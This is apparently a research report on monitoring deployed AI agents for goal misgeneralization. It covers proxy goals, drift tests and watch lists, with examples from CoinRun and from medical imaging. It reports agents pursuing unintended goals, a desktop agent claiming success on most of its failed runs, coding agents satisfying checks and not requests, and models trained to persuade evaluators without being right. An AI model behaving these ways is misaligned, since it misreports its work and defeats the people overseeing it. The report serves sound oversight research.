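# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents for the Breakdown of Goal-Relevant Correlations

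## What does it mean for a proxy and the intended goal to come apart?

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal, such as a program that plays a game, a robot controller, or a language model that books meetings or repairs software. Developers make most agents by training them, which means scoring their behaviour in many practice situations and adjusting them until the scores are high. Developers cannot tell from high scores alone which goal an agent has learned to pursue, because if two goals always went together in training, an agent pursuing either one would get the same scores. The difference appears later, when the agent is deployed and the two goals require different actions.

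In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, worth 10 points, and in every training level it lay at the far right, against the end wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got that far, so "move right" describes what it had learned better than "go to the wall".

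### The terms

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve, in this case getting the coin. A proxy, or training-time correlate, is a feature or objective that was correlated with the intended goal in training, such as moving right. A distinguishing case is a situation in which pursuing the proxy requires different actions from pursuing the intended goal, such as a level with the coin on a side ledge halfway along. A level with the coin directly in the runner's path doesn't qualify, because an agent that ignores coins picks it up anyway. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by working out how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident.

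A breakdown occurs when a proxy stops tracking the intended goal in the situations the agent meets. This can happen partway through a task, and the agent's own actions can cause it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples on a grid while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward themselves. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, making shields useless, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples.

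This failure is called goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite correct training feedback. The two papers define it differently. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's recorded path: either something seeking a reward produced it, averaged over many candidate rewards, or a fixed mechanism with no goal did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low in the new situations and the goal-seeking explanation makes the path more probable. On a grid small enough to compute both, the probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where its target used to be and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition also does not formally specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, so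 anyone building a monitor has to choose that threshold.

Shah and colleagues' definition does not depend on reward, so it also covers systems that never went through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward). The agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning or better prompting would be enough for it to do so. Its behaviour must be inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with some other goal. The definition leaves open whether the agent represents that other goal internally. In their language-model example, they showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering.

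### The formal account

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize the idea of a distinguishing case to support a training method meant to prevent the failure. Their setup has a set of possible cases, an intended goal R and a proxy goal R′. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. A policy's value in a case is its expected total reward under R, with later rewards discounted.

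- A case is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for R′ is also best for R.
- A case is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for R′ falls short of the best achievable value under R by more than C.

The constant C sets how much damage must be possible before a case counts as distinguishing. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is an increase in how often such cases occur, from a share α of training to a share β of deployment, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. All other cases are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to zero, so that training rarely penalises the proxy, and β is close to one. In Langosco and colleagues' original CoinRun setup, α was exactly zero.

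A small α is dangerous because training can accept a policy that does badly in deployment. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing cases and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no bigger than ε, training accepts it. In deployment, the same policy can lose more than C in a share β of cases, which is more than βC on average. For example, take the invented values α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5. The average loss is then at most 0.01 in training, which is within tolerance, but can exceed 0.45 in deployment.

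More exact optimisation would shrink ε, but it does not help when α is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two goals have exactly the same set of best policies in the training environments, a training procedure with no preference among fully capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. Both results establish only a possibility. Real training procedures do have preferences, and the odds of getting the proxy depend on them.

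The formal account also compares two points in time, training and deployment. But an operator watches a stream of cases in which β may rise gradually over months, and usually knows neither β nor R′ at the start.

### Failures that resemble it

An agent can do badly in a new situation because it is incompetent or because it skilfully pursues a proxy. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it failed through incompetence, getting stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random would have, whereas getting stuck incurs few penalties.

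A wrongly specified reward is a different fault, because the agent does well on a reward that is itself wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Under goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues note, the agent scores poorly even on the training reward. This suggests a rough test for distinguishing the two faults when a deployed agent behaves badly, which is to check whether the behavior scores high on the training reward. The test needs a clear record of what training rewarded, which doesn't always exist. InstructGPT, an early assistant model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization,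 because its raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness and may have rewarded such advice.

Some drift does no harm. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model meets in training and those it meets in deployment. Feature drift is a narrower term for a change over time in the distribution of one or more measured inputs or learned features. Neither implies that the correlation between the proxy and the goal has broken down. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for two groups, one of which shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%. The members of each group look the same as before, so a model that separated the groups well still does. The paper proposes raising an alarm only when the model's error rises by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. This rule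 screens out harmless drift, but a rise in error can still come from incompetence as easily as from a proxy that no longer tracks the goal.

### Why task metrics can look healthy throughout

We should expect an agent with the wrong goal to behave steadily and capably in unfamiliar conditions, so such behaviour is not evidence that an agent has the right goal, though people tend to read it that way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. The agents' choices were coherent, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences among these objects. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score fitted to some of the pairings, the scores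 correctly predicted about 90% of the time which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairings.

The measure of success may itself be the proxy, or something close to it. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, conventionally trained agents that ignored the intended goal when it differed from the proxy still earned high proxy reward. A dashboard tracking that reward would have shown no problem. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice meets her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she wants video calls, but the assistant keeps reserving tables, and a count of confirmed reservations would show no decline.

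Averages can hide a breakdown even when the measure is sound. If 5% of cases distinguish the proxy from the goal and the agent loses half the available value in each, the average falls by only 0.025, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

For current language-model agents, the nearest evidence concerns ordinary task failure rather than broken proxies, but it shows how little some popular metrics capture. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its patches were wrong. An operator tracking completion or consistency between runs would have thought the model was working well. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested an agent that operates a desktop computer and found that 64 of its 71 failed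 runs ended with a claim of success. They saw no sign of strategic deception. *Building to the Test* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report. Its coding agents delivered what the checks covered rather than what the request asked for. The paper attributes this to what a check leaves unconstrained even when an agent passes it without cheating.

How far the game results apply to stronger systems is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple agents. In one, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a maze only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful the agent went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake, but a model that can explain a mistake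 may still make it. The paper's objection is also aimed at predictions of catastrophe, and it grants that some goal misgeneralization may arise and escape detection, which is enough to justify monitoring. It is harder to establish how often the failure happens unprompted, since Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and such examples are little evidence of its frequency.

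### What a monitor can observe

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls checks that a system continues to work as intended "functionality monitoring". Experts at the institute's workshops complained that it is often unclear what exactly to monitor. One can look for a broken proxy in three places: the world in which the agent acts, the agent's internals, and its behaviour.

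The world includes the inputs that reach the agent and the outcomes that follow. In CoinRun, the coin's position is an input, and whether the player gets the coin is an outcome. Outcomes are the most direct evidence if someone has labels for them, meaning trustworthy records of whether the intended goal was met in each case. Labels are often late, expensive or missing. Mehta points out that operators of coding agents rarely have a reliable test for each fix. Inputs are easier to monitor, but a change in them shows only that the cases are different, not whether the agent will follow the proxy or the intended goal.

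The internals of a neural network are its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. Probes can catch an error before the agent acts, whereas logs and output checks expose it only afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that read an agent's activations before it uses a software tool and then allow the step, block it or send it for review. However, probes require access to the model's internals, which many operators lack.

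Behaviour means the agent's actions and, for language models, the reasoning they write out. Actions are evidence about an agent's goals only in distinguishing cases, because in all other cases an agent that pursues the proxy well also does what its designers want. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, even a thousand flawless runs don't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or just heading right. Operators can address this with a behavioural canary, a test case with a known right action that they run during deployment to check whether the agent still acts as intended.

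A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases in which it raises an alarm. False alarms matter because an alarm may hand the task to a fallback, a simpler or human-run way of handling it when the operator does not trust the agent to continue. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) studies a robot controller that takes images and written instructions. Read-outs of the goal from the model's internals flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did something the instruction had forbidden, but they also flagged all 25 runs in which it had merely stalled, a false-alarm rate of 100%. The read-outs reflected the goal named in the instruction and did no better than a rule that checked for the word "not".

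AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor that Kumar and colleagues built for their desktop agent reached 0.828 when it scored finished runs. As a live alarm, it caught 42.3% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. These are respectable results for detecting task failure, but they may not carry over to detecting a broken proxy. The monitor relies on signs of struggle, such as long runs, unexpected screens and phrases like "not working", and Kumar and colleagues report that it is weak on failures that are fast and quiet. An agent that runs smoothly past the coin would show very few of these signs.

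## Which proxies should be watched?

Most monitors need a list of candidate proxies. If nobody has noticed that the coin always lies at the right-hand end, nobody will log its position or build a level that puts it somewhere else. A useful watch list includes each proxy, the reason it correlated with the intended goal in training, and a case where pursuing the proxy would lead to different behavior from pursuing the goal.

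### Drawing up the list

The first proxies to watch are those that always accompanied success in training. In the games that Langosco and colleagues studied, these could be a direction (right), a place (the corner of a maze where the cheese always lay), a visible feature of the goal object (its colour) or a means to the goal (keys that open chests). They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the goal itself, for instance because they use simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often.

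Training data can also leave the goal ambiguous in less obvious ways. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns Alice's preferences about cost, stops and night flights from her past bookings. She dislikes all three, and stops most of all. Every flight she turned down had a stop and every flight she took had none, so her choices are equally consistent with her liking expensive night flights. A choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would distinguish the two explanations.

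The next step is to run such cases and see what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding occasions when it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). "Colour" is too coarse an entry for the watch list, however. A computer stores an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through a particular channel. When offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. But the channel explains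 only part of the pattern. In a regression, agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line.

Each retrained agent needs its own test. In the same study, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, could change which object an agent preferred. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

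As in CoinRun, the results need correcting for accidental contact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

It is safer to base the list on what the agent does than on its own estimates of reward. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a component that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall when it could. Someone who looked only at the critic would have put the wrong proxy on the list.

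### How much variety in training is enough?

Training can remove a proxy if it includes enough cases that distinguish it from the goal, and CoinRun required very few. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and rarer still with more. In the formal account's notation, using 2% raises α from zero to at most 0.02. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position slightly in every level. When its positions were spread evenly over the last 20% of the level, the trained agents went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Similarly, in their game with monsters and shields, agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

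In the maze with the cheese, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear during training. The agent improved, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. So 2% is not a general threshold, and varying something in training is not enough to take it off the list. How often training broke a correlation does help rank the entries. Correlations that training never broke belong at the top, and those it broke often can go lower, provided the agent passes the distinguishing cases.

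### Predicting preferences from the training history

If developers could predict which proxies an agent is likely to learn, they would know which entries to test first. Brown and Young tried to make such predictions for the maze agents described in the previous section. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object each, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, making 108 agents in all. They tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pairing of 24 objects, with 100 episodes in each. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

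The fitted scores mentioned earlier matched the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairings, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had also seen distracting objects in training. Because the researchers fitted the scores to each agent's other choices, the figure doesn't show that anyone could have predicted an agent's preferences before testing it.

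The preferences did depend on training in regular ways, though. Some features were more salient than others, meaning agents were more likely to keep pursuing them in new mazes. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The general preference for shape is roughly the opposite of the yellow gem result, so I would not expect a general rule about colour and shape to hold for other networks or images.

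Values from early training also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly. For example, training on red crosses after red diamonds increased the preference for red but produced only a weak preference for crosses. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A watch list should therefore cover what accompanied success at every stage of training, including stages whose goals the developers have since replaced.

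Brown and Young's method for predicting all this is called latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the whole network, it simulates how a handful of numbers would change during training:

1. Each object gets a value v = φ · Sw. Here φ records the object's colour and shape, w is a list of ten adjustable numbers, and S is a fixed table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
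2. The predicted chance of reaching an object is proportional to e^v, with a weight of 1 for reaching nothing.
3. For each training stage, the method adjusts w step by step to make reaching that stage's goal more likely. A constant τ keeps the prediction from becoming certain. Without distracting objects, the process would settle when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
4. The final w from one stage becomes the starting point for the next, which is how early values can persist.

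If w starts at zero and training runs until w settles, the value of any other object φ′ is (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ), where φ is the training goal. The second factor measures how similar the two objects are for learning. With the fitted numbers and a red cross as the goal, a blue cross gets about 63% of the goal's value and a red diamond about 29%. The method therefore predicts, before any testing, that this agent will usually choose the blue cross over the red diamond.

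Across all the agents, predictions from training history alone had a directional accuracy of 87.71%, or 79.03% excluding the outcome in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%, respectively. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order seems to matter more in particular cases than overall. The method also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well when fitted only on single-stage agents. But it needs a description of the features in advance, so it can help rank the entries on a watch list but can't discover a feature that nobody described.

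### Shortcuts in medical imaging

Medical imaging offers more realistic examples, though the systems are classifiers rather than agents. Researchers call the failure shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easily available cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation. Shah and colleagues argue that such cases can be seen as goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier that was more likely to predict the disease for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

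Chest drains are among the best-documented shortcuts. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains but may miss the condition in untreated patients. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six newer models did better on images with drains. When Pedersen and colleagues trained classifiers on the internals of one of these models, the scores were closer, at 0.840 and 0.812. However, their drain labels were unreliable, because three of the five images they inspected showed a drain that the label had missed.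 Such errors can hide a shortcut, so the usefulness of watching a proxy depends on how accurately it is recorded.

Another shortcut is the hospital an image came from. Laboratories stain tissue samples differently and use different scanners, which leaves traces in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten models that turn tissue images into numerical representations. A simple classifier could use these representations to identify which of five medical centres an image came from, with up to 99.3% accuracy.

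That makes the hospital a candidate, but the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that decoding the hospital doesn't show that a model relies on it. De Jong and colleagues got closer to showing reliance by examining errors. Their cancer classifier labelled each image by the most similar images in the training set. If the hospital made no difference, about one in five of the similar images that led to a wrong label would have come from the same hospital as the image being labelled. For one model, more than 95% of the closest images did.

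Both shortcuts can go straight onto a watch list, alongside the coin:

| Proxy | Why it went with the goal | Distinguishing case | What to record in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end of the level | The coin always lay there | A coin halfway along, on a side ledge | Position of the coin |
| Chest drain | Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs | A collapsed lung with no drain, or a drain with no collapsed lung | Whether the X-ray shows a drain |
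| Hospital signature | Some diseases are more common at some hospitals | The same tissue, with another laboratory's stain or scanner | Hospital, stain and scanner |

A model that relies on such a proxy can fail badly when the correlation breaks. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart came from one X-ray view and every normal image from another. Their model was 97.9% accurate while this link held and about 40% accurate when the researchers swapped the views. The perfect link was artificial, so the size of the drop does not indicate how much accuracy a model would lose in hospitals.

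Larger pretrained models have not made these entries obsolete. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that such models need less data and perform better overall but do not solve the shortcut problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports progress on hospital signatures, with extra training improving robustness across hospitals for every model tested. An operator should retest that entry after such training, and the result may justify moving it down the list.

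### What a list leaves out

A watch list contains only the proxies that someone thought of. Shah and colleagues stress that many features stay fixed and unnoticed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or of a major world war. Nobody could list them all, and nobody knows what fraction would cause trouble if they changed.

Searching for groups of cases on which a model does badly can uncover some missing entries. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used this approach to investigate why pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. The search pointed to chest drains, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. But this works only if the proxy already causes errors in the available data. *Mask of Truth* tested image classifiers after masking parts of the images. Their performance gave strong evidence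 of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in glaucoma detection, where shortcuts may be better hidden, according to the paper.

It is also unclear how far the maze results apply to language-model agents. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two training stages, with one random seed per agent. Their goals were combinations of a colour and a shape, whereas a request to repair software can't be described so simply. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that repeating their experiment on frontier models would be infeasible because it requires retraining the same system hundreds of times.

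For those agents, the list has to come mostly from knowledge of the task. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that learns to get people to click "merge" on its proposed changes, because writing useful code was the best way to do that in training. "Reviewer approval" would be an obvious entry for a real coding agent, and the distinguishing case would be a change that looks right to a hurried reviewer but leaves out part of the request.

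## Does drift in the input features reveal a breakdown?

Once operators have a watch list, they can log the listed features for every case the agent handles and check for changes. The advantage is that nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. But a monitor that checks the features one at a time can miss a breakdown, because the proxy and the goal can stop occurring together while each stays as common as before.

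### How a drift test works

The standard procedure compares cases from a reference window, a period when the operator knew how well the system was working, with cases from a recent window, such as the last 30 days. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tried windows of 15, 30 and 45 days and found the usual trade-off that longer windows give steadier readings but detect a change later.

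The reference window can stay fixed or move forward with the recent one. A fixed reference is better for detecting a broken proxy, because the operator wants to know whether a correlation that held in training still holds. With a moving reference, a correlation that weakens slightly each month may never produce a large difference between the two windows. A sudden break would stand out at first, but the difference would disappear once the reference window had filled with cases from after the break.

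The next step is a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if both windows came from the same distribution. For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in each window, written F(z), and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

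For many features at once, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a similarity function that equals 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference window) + (average similarity within the recent window) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows)

MMD² is close to zero when the windows come from the same distribution. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the operator pools all the cases, then randomly splits them into two new groups and recomputes MMD², perhaps 999 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

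The last step is to correct for repeated testing. A test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of windows in which nothing has changed. With 20 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which makes real changes harder to detect. Repeated testing over time causes the same problem, since a single daily test at 5% would give about 18 false alarms a year. The correction is also less exact for a stream of data because, as *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) points out, successive tests share a reference or have overlapping windows, so they are not independent.

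How much these tests detect depends heavily on the number of cases. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated shifts in two small image datasets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. Their best method, which tested each of a classifier's output scores separately, detected 47% of the shifts with 100 recent images and 79% with 10,000. They were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint ones, but this is weak evidence about broken proxies because the simulated shifts often moved individual features too.

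### When every feature looks normal

In a hypothetical game, an agent must take either the left or the right corridor. One corridor contains a coin, and one, possibly the same one, contains a lamp. The intended goal is to get the coin, and the lamp's position is a proxy for the coin's. The coin and the lamp are each on the right in half of all levels. They are in the same corridor in 99% of training levels but only 50% of deployment levels.

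| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp right, coin right | 49.5% | 25% |
| Lamp left, coin left | 49.5% | 25% |
| Lamp right, coin left | 0.5% | 25% |
| Lamp left, coin right | 0.5% | 25% |
| Lamp right, in total | 50% | 50% |
| Coin right, in total | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation | 0.98 | 0 |

If two features are each present half the time, their correlation is (p − 0.25) / 0.25, where p is the share of cases in which both are present. In training, p is 0.495, so the correlation is 0.98. In deployment, the correlation is zero.

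Testing the lamp's position alone or the coin's position alone can't detect the change, however much data is collected, because each distribution is the same before and after. Monitoring the agent's choices doesn't help either. An agent that follows the lamp goes right half the time before and after the change, although its success rate falls from 99% to 50%.

A joint test detects the change. Suppose the similarity of two levels is 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0.25 if they match on neither. The average similarity is about 0.623 within the training levels, and 0.5625 both within the deployed levels and between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.623 + 0.5625 − 2 × 0.5625, or about 0.06, whereas the same calculation on either feature alone gives zero.

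Once the lamp is on the watch list, an even simpler method is to count disagreements. A random sample of 20 audited levels would contain an average of 0.2 disagreements before the change and 10 after it. An operator who raised an alarm at three or more would get a false alarm in about one sample in 1,000 and miss the change in about one in 5,000. Detecting smaller breaks requires auditing more levels. If agreement fell only to 90%, the same rule would catch the change in about a third of samples. With 100 audited levels and an alarm at five or more disagreements, the operator would catch it about 98% of the time, with a false alarm in roughly one sample in 300.

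Each disagreement is a distinguishing case, so the audit also estimates β, the share of such cases in deployment. An agent that really pursues the coin would be unaffected, so an alarm here is only a reason to examine the agent's behaviour.

Pullu and colleagues found that joint tests detected changes that separate tests missed. They used 20 artificial data streams in five families, designed to keep the distribution of the inputs fixed while changing their relation to a label. Joint tests that included the label detected the change in every family. Tests of individual input features detected it in only one family, where a quirk of the data generator had altered a column. Even with the label among the columns tested separately, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction detected no change in two families.

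They also tried this on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The table had no real outcome column, so they invented a label that at first depended on how visually similar two items were and later depended partly on how similar their text was. A model that had learned to rely on visual similarity would then have been using a broken proxy, but they tested only detectors, not such a model. When the change was strong, a fast version of MMD detected it in 80.4% of the affected stretches of data, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The change was easier to detect than the one in the lamp example in one respect, because the label also became more common. When the change altered fewer than 0.6% of labels over the whole stream, no test detected it reliably.

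Those tests had to look for any difference across 11 columns. Someone who knows which two features to compare can detect much smaller changes. If disagreement between them rises from 1% to 1.5%, for instance, 10,000 audited cases will contain about 150 disagreements instead of the expected 100, a difference of five standard deviations. Statisticians are also developing tests for changes in dependence itself. *Detecting Copula Structural Changes* (2026) tests for changes in a copula, which describes how variables depend on each other separately from how each is distributed. Its simulations include a rank correlation that jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through the data.

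### Measuring the goal feature

The joint distribution is useful only if someone measures the goal feature, which is usually the expensive part. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes takes more labels than detecting a change in how common the outcomes are. Detecting a change in the relation requires the joint distribution, not just the distribution of the outcomes.

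The measurement also has to be independent of the agent. Suppose the operator of the corridor game had no record of the coin's position and used the agent's estimate instead. If the agent had learned to infer the coin's position from the lamp, its estimate would agree with the lamp in both training and deployment, and the operator would find no disagreements in the audit. An estimate from a second model trained on the same data could have the same problem. If reviewer approval is the suspected proxy for a coding agent, the goal feature might be whether an engineer who has not seen the agent's summary judges that the change fulfills the request.

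The measurement doesn't have to be perfect. If an independent record of the coin's position is wrong 5% of the time, we expect about 1.2 disagreements in 20 cases before the change and still 10 after it. Errors that vary over time cause more trouble. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity might fall because people are listening less, or because a failed database join has filled in zeros for some active users. Both causes produce the same drift in the data but need different responses. A fault in recording the goal feature could likewise look like a breakdown, so it is worth checking a few disagreements by hand before blaming the agent.

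The choice of cases to audit matters too. If a hospital checked its pneumothorax classifier only on patients who already had chest drains, it would miss the untreated patients for whom the proxy fails. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, studied a related problem, in which all the available data contain the same misleading correlation. They took a stream of 40,000 examples in which the rule for labelling simple shapes changed three times, then overrode some labels so that anything green or square counted as positive. A model could do well on such data while ignoring size, which mattered to the true rules. An existing detector, which monitors how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions, mostly missed the changes or reported them late. A modified version that let an expert mark features as spurious caught more of the changes, and required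 the expert to answer between 13 and 106 questions over the whole stream.

Lalletti and Teso's study is closer to the subject of broken proxies than most drift research, but it tests nearly the opposite event, in which the misleading correlation stays in place throughout and hides other changes. They leave correlations that change over time to future work.

Some methods try to detect changed correlations without labels by monitoring feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a formal example with two normally distributed inputs that start uncorrelated and become correlated. Neither input's own distribution changes, but the attributions do, because the credit given to one input depends partly on what its value implies about the other. In similar experiments, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature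 Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that comparing attributions was more sensitive to a changed correlation than comparing inputs or predictions. This could help when the proxy and the goal feature are both inputs to the model, but not when the model never receives the goal feature, such as whether a patch will satisfy the person who asked for it.

### Chest X-rays in the first COVID-19 wave

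The best-known field test of drift detection in medical imaging used a sudden real-world change, the arrival of COVID-19. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A classifier predicted 14 findings from each image. In March 2020, X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19 became much more common, while visits for other conditions fell.

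The researchers represented each X-ray by 512 numbers from an image-compressing network and the classifier's 14 outputs. They used MMD to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. This combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly stable throughout.

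In Mississauga, the inputs changed visibly while average performance held up, almost the reverse of the corridor example, where performance collapses even though each feature looks the same. The study therefore supports monitoring inputs as well as performance, but it concerns general drift and gives no evidence that a proxy had broken. The stable AUROC should also be interpreted with care, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labels too. An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with tests for harm within subgroups.

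The method was more sensitive to some simulated changes in the patient population than to others. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With only 500 images, the test did not detect even a 50% increase in male patients. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so a warning could come too late to be useful.

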